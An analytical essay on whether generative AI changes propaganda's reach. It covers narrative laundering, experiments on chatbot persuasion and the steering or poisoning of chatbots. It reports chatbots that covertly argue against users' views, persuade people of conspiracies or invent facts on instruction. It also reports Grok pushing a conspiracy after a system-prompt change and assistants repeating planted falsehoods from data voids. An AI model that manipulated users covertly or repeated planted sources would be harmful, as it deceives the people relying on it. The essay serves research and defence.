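DiResta explains reach through influencers, algorithms and crowds, which feed one another. In *The machinery of modern propaganda*, an interview with Molloy, she describes how this involves an ordinary user. An algorithm shows the user a post about an emerging trend because it predicts a reaction. The user reposts it or adds a comment, publicly taking a side. The post then reaches the user's friends, who trust it more because the user sent it. Each person who joins in becomes more committed, and people who see everyone discussing a claim take that as a sign that it is legitimate. DiResta sums this up as "if you make it trend, you make it true." She credits the French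 sociologist Jacques Ellul, who argued in the 1960s that propaganda works best when it invites people to participate rather than trying to change their beliefs.

A government can try to start this process through several kinds of channels. Goldstein and DiResta, in *Full-Spectrum Propaganda in the Social Media Era*, sort these channels by whether they are overt or covert and whether they are broadcast or social. State television is overt and broadcast, a diplomat's account is overt and social, and a network of fake personas is covert and social. State television has an audience, but its viewers know who is speaking. A fake persona hides its sponsor but usually starts with no followers. States can get around these weaknesses by using the channels together.

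Goldstein and DiResta describe two propaganda tactics. In inauthentic amplification, fake accounts like and share content from an openly state-sponsored source so that ordinary users overestimate its support. In deceptive sourcing, a media outlet cites as evidence a persona or front that its own side created. Georgetown's McCourt School gives the example of Russian state-linked outlets that embedded tweets from journalists invented by Russian troll factories. Such a persona only has to look independent, because the outlet supplies the audience.

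AI can produce the fake supporters and fake witnesses for both tactics, but it cannot supply the outlet's audience. A state can also pay for an audience directly. Goldstein and DiResta observed in 2024 that China was secretly hiring real influencers, who they thought could have far more impact at that point than AI-powered fakes.

### Whether AI only cuts costs

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a stronger claim in 2023, writing in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* that "the bottleneck has always been distributing disinformation, not generating it," and that AI had not changed this. In their view, AI lowers propagandists' costs but gives them no new capabilities. They concluded that watermarks and tools for detecting AI content "solve a non-problem," and that society should strengthen existing defenses such as fact-checking.

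The benefit of cheaper writing depends on what else the operator has to pay for. Suppose a false story costs $100 to write and $900 in payments to the influencers who spread it. A budget of $90,000 covers 90 stories, and only 10 more if AI makes the writing free. But an operator who pays nobody and hopes that someone picks a story up spends the whole budget on writing. If AI cuts the cost of a story from $100 to $1, that operator gets 100 times as many attempts. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim is therefore more convincing for campaigns that buy their distribution than for those that rely on luck.

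DiResta agrees with them about distribution but does not go as far on capabilities. She told Georgetown's McCourt School that generative AI "may enable entirely new" tactics, such as fake personas that respond to people and trolling that adapts to its targets. If such a persona could win followers by itself, AI would help with distribution as well as content. Some of the pro-Trump avatars on TikTok found audiences, though human performers had already done so.

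### The Storm-1516 study

A December 2026 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences offers a better test than counts of likes. Patrick Warren and Linvill, who co-wrote the paper, explained it to Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. The researchers followed 11 invented stories from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516, all about the supposed extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. One was the yacht story that DC Weekly had carried. Others involved a villa in Egypt, a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewelry for his wife.

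The campaign spreads such stories by narrative laundering. The operators invent a story and place it somewhere online, then use influencers to introduce it to communities that want to believe it. Finally, real people repeat it without knowing where it came from. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) describes a campaign that used this method to spread false stories faster, in greater volume and more cheaply than Soviet propagandists could. Unlike the Internet Research Agency, that campaign did not depend mainly on building up fake personas.

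The new study measures how much of a conversation a story takes up. The researchers counted the posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy and calculated what share also contained a story's keyword, before and after the story's release. For the jewelry story, the keyword was "Cartier". Almost nobody had mentioned Cartier together with Zelenskyy before the Russians did, and it is hard to discuss the story without using the word. The main result required only these counts, which helped because X has made full data expensive and difficult to get. The researchers also read a large sample of posts to check that the keywords were finding posts about the stories.

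In the week after its release, a story accounted for an average of about 8 percent of posts about Zelenskyy on X. Some people also looked the stories up on Google.

The 8 percent share does not measure how many people believed the story, because people who mocked or debunked the Cartier claim also used the word, as did any fake accounts that helped push it. The 11 stories may also have spread more than most, since they were well documented and researchers are more likely to document a story that spreads. Even so, a rise from almost nothing to 8 percent is far more than "yelling into the void." Linvill argues that the Russians want to change what people talk about rather than what they think, partly because policymakers may mistake the talk for public opinion.

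This supports DiResta's account of how propaganda spreads, since the campaign succeeded by getting influencers to pass its stories to receptive crowds. It fits her rule about trends especially well, because the stories could take over part of the conversation without persuading most of the people in it. It is also consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's view that distribution was the hard part. The study did not compare AI-written stories with others, so it can't show whether AI did more for the campaign than lower its costs. It does show that a campaign whose own posts get little engagement may still matter if other people spread its stories.

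### Corrections need an audience too

Fact-checking, the defense that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, also has to reach people. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) describes how DiResta ran into this problem when she built an AI system to correct rumors about the midterm elections. The system writes for Community Notes, X's program for adding corrections to posts. Users write the notes and rate them, and X shows a note only after enough raters with different perspectives agree that it is fair and accurate. DiResta likes the idea because people who distrust professional fact-checkers may accept a correction from other users.

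Her bot monitors users' requests for notes about US elections, searches for evidence and drafts a correction. It uses several language models to sort requests, write drafts and check one another's work, and DiResta approves each note before it goes to the raters. The bot often has trouble finding evidence. Many state and local government websites block bots, and officials may answer a rumor only on Facebook or X, where the bot can't necessarily read the reply. It has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information elsewhere. On election day, officials are also too busy to investigate every suspicious video.

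Even an accurate Community Note may never appear. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June, posts on X claimed that a late update of 24,000 ballots had included no votes for the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt. The rumor began when an influencer took screenshots of the Associated Press website while it was updating the count, and Musk helped spread it. Contributors proposed about 50 Community Notes to correct it, but none won enough agreement to appear, as DiResta reported in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026).

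AI has made Community Notes on X much cheaper to write. The publication Indicator found that eight bots were writing half of them, and the think tank R Street estimated that AI notes had replaced between $577,000 and $3.4 million worth of professional fact-checkers' work over the period it studied. But people still have to read and rate each note, and they have limited time. R Street suggests that X direct them first to the writers with the best notes.

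## Whether persuasive chatbots change the picture

DiResta's October 2026 essay *Production, Persuasion, and Power* opens with propagandists who used Anthropic's chatbot Claude for office work. Iranian state propagandists used it to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns and plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to mass-produce articles. According to the essay's summary, generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but it remains unclear whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

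In these examples the audience never interacts with the chatbot, but a chatbot can also argue with people directly, a tactic the 2023 report anticipated. If such conversations change enough minds, a campaign might succeed with a small audience, and reach would matter less than DiResta says.

### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of the models, which was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

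Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. For GPT-4.5, the conversation was 52 percent more persuasive.

Individual personalization added much less. The team gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on these plus nine facts such as age and party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1. The 2023 report had left open how much more persuasive a personalized message would be than a good general one, and in these experiments it was only slightly more persuasive. GoLaxy claims to have much richer profiles, so the result doesn't rule out its approach, but it gives little reason to believe the company's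 sales pitch. The result also doesn't settle the value of tailoring messages to a group, which can help a foreign operator pass for a member.

The instruction to supply facts also made some models less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 62 percent of GPT-4o's claims as accurate under that instruction, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. But the errors don't seem to explain the persuasion, because a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one told to use real ones.

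Chatbots can still persuade people of falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with AI models. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Instructing the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Arguments for a conspiracy had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, which matters for DiResta's account because in it a rumor spreads when people pass it on.

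In a later set of experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analyzed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, the people and the AI both argued about British policy.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
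|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which was not statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

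That lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Normally it answered almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, this number predicted persuasion very well, so the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply in a few minutes. That advantage probably matters less in replies to a post on X, which are usually short, but an AI that matches a champion debater there would still be far cheaper than the debater.

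In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, the effect on donations had also disappeared.

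### Why the experiments leave out reach

Both teams recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. This is a sensible way to measure a conversation's effect, but it removes the difficulty DiResta emphasizes, which is getting people's attention. David Rand, a Cornell professor who worked on the 2025 experiments, similarly says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it, and that getting them to engage is difficult.

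A hypothetical campaign shows how much this matters. Suppose it targets a million voters and 1 in 1,000 agrees to talk to its chatbot. If those 1,000 people move by an average of 10 points, the average shift across the whole target group is:

10 points × 1/1,000 = 0.01 points

Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would raise this figure only to 0.02, while getting 1 in 100 people to talk to it would raise the figure to 0.1. The campaign has far more to gain from a larger audience because persuasion is already strong and participation is close to zero.

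Reaching people also costs money. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included that cost when they compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional methods, as Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. The saving is useful to a campaign but much smaller than the near-zero cost of generating text would suggest.

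Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did the same, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

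Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, compared with 21 percentage points for the one open conversation. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The experiment fits DiResta's emphasis on attention. The covert chatbot already had users, but they had not come to it to debate economic policy.

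### The search for effects outside experiments

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that AI's persuasive power has not had the effects on politics that one might expect. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, about 90 percent of it by Republicans. Yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points, the opposite of what a late swing toward the party that spent more on AI ads would have produced. He also points to the five little-noticed influence operations that OpenAI disclosed in May 2024.

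The polling argument is weak. It concerns ads made with AI, not conversations with chatbots, and polls can miss for many reasons. Republicans might have done even worse without the ads.

Tadepalli's example of chatbots that text voters is more relevant. Citing CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, he writes that 1.7 percent of one campaign's targets responded, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. So about 2 or 3 in every 1,000 targets had a long conversation. If each of them moved by 10 points, as in the experiments, the average across all targets would move by about 0.02 or 0.03 points. Shorter exchanges might add something, but the hypothetical figure of 1 in 1,000 was not far off.

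One reply is that real effects may exist but be hard to detect. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could not detect a shift of 0.03. In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, which worked on both sets of conversation experiments, lists recent cases of propagandists and extremists using AI, but cautions that such cases do not show how effective the influence is. Linch, who writes for the research organization Forethought, says in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) that it is "surprisingly difficult to know" how persuasive current AI systems are, though he thinks they probably don't out-persuade professionals in the real world.

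This reply works best for small effects. A shift of a few hundredths of a point could matter in an extremely close election without showing up in the polls, but if AI moved a whole electorate by several points, the change would be much harder to miss.

Polls can also measure the wrong thing. According to Jackson and Hendrix, Storm-1516 mainly tries to change what people talk about, and it could succeed without changing any poll result. But its stories spread through influencers, so they aren't evidence that chatbots are persuading people unnoticed.

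### Chatbots that already have an audience

The strongest challenge to DiResta's emphasis on reach comes from chatbots that people already use. A propagandist with a new chatbot has to attract users, but hundreds of millions of people already consult general-purpose chatbots every week, and some ask about politics. Anyone who can influence those answers can reach these people without having to build an audience. A chatbot's owner can influence the answers by changing the chatbot, and outsiders can try by planting material for it to find.

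#### Owners who steer the answers

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa regardless of what users asked. The phrase refers to a conspiracy theory that white South Africans are being systematically exterminated. DiResta wrote about the episode two days later in a newsletter titled *We're all trying to find the guy who did this...*. One of her examples starts with a user's video of a kitten playing with water. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation begins.

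The episode showed that a few lines of instructions can change what a chatbot tells all its users. The attempt was also clumsy, since users could hardly miss it. An owner who wanted to persuade people would presumably be subtler, but the experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that subtle persuasion is weak.

But a weak effect on a huge audience can add up. Suppose half of a country's voters use one chatbot and its owner shifts their opinions by 1 point, as in the eight-week experiment. The average shift across all voters is then 0.5 points, which can decide a close election and is about 50 times the result for the hypothetical campaign that 1 in 1,000 people talked to. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments measured opinion differently. It also probably overstates the owner's influence, because the covert chatbot argued against each participant's existing view, while an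 owner promoting a cause could not convert people who already agreed.

If *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) is right, an owner has to steer a chatbot deliberately to get even this effect. In that study, models persuaded people when researchers told them to argue for a side, but their ordinary political leanings had no measurable effect on users.

DiResta discussed this kind of power with Rand on a Lawfare podcast, *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026). The conversation covered the political stakes of training data and system prompts, and the case for requiring transparency. If companies had to publish their system prompts, outsiders could spot a change like the one to Grok, but they would have more trouble spotting a slant the company had trained into the model.

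The owner also chooses which sources a chatbot relies on. DiResta discussed this problem in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, a November 2025 newsletter about Wikipedia and Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that xAI had launched the month before. She writes that whoever controls which sources Wikipedia considers reliable controls what machines "and then people" learn about the world. She therefore takes Larry Sanger seriously when he says Wikipedia should treat The Epoch Times, a right-wing newspaper, as reliable. Sanger co-founded Wikipedia and is now its leading critic. He doesn't own a chatbot, but a change in Wikipedia's rules could affect many chatbots' answers. Musk could influence a chatbot's answers without changing Wikipedia, because his company owns both a chatbot and an encyclopedia.

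#### Outsiders who plant the sources

Outsiders can influence a chatbot that searches the web for answers, even without access to the chatbot itself. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of sexual abuse. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, until X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika and other researchers connected the video, which was probably AI-generated, to Storm-1516.

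The next morning, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether anyone had made such an accusation. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI Overview above Google's search results all repeated the falsehood, and the AI Overview cited pages that had nothing about the subject. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, discusses the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. She argues that AI now distributes propaganda as well as producing it, and that a chatbot gives a claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post."

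She attributes the failure to a data void, a subject on which little reliable information exists yet. A new rumor has one almost by definition, because the operators have published their story while journalists are still checking it. A chatbot that searches the web therefore finds mainly the false version. Search engines had the same weakness in the last decade, when they returned Kremlin propaganda on subjects with little coverage. The same lack of reliable information can leave DiResta's fact-checking bot without evidence to correct a rumor.

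NewsGuard tested what the chatbots would answer, but nobody has reported how many voters asked them, so the case does not show that chatbots gave the story a large audience. Someone who asks whether Talarico faces such an accusation has probably heard the rumor already, perhaps from the video on X. If so, the chatbot adds credibility more than reach. This could still matter a great deal, because some people looked up earlier Storm-1516 stories on Google, and a false confirmation would reach them just as they were trying to check. Brandt doubts that the operators were deliberately targeting chatbots. They may simply have benefited from a video they made for social media.

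The weakness extends beyond Google and Microsoft. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI, a group that studies disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and the French model Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of 128 answers. GDI chose subjects where it had already found data voids, so the figure doesn't describe chatbots' answers in general.

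At least one operation appears to have targeted AI systems. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) reports that a marketing firm working for the Israeli government created a fake American think tank, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. The institute published more than 100 reports without bylines in little more than a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. By DiResta's standard, the number of reports is evidence only of effort. But if a chatbot uses one of them in an answer, the operators can reach people who would never have visited the site, so being able to produce text easily also helps them distribute it.

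Brandt wants AI companies to make their chatbots warn users when information on a subject is scarce or comes from few sources. GDI proposes that chatbots exclude sites that researchers have attributed to hostile states. This would help against established propaganda sites, but not against a new front that nobody has identified.
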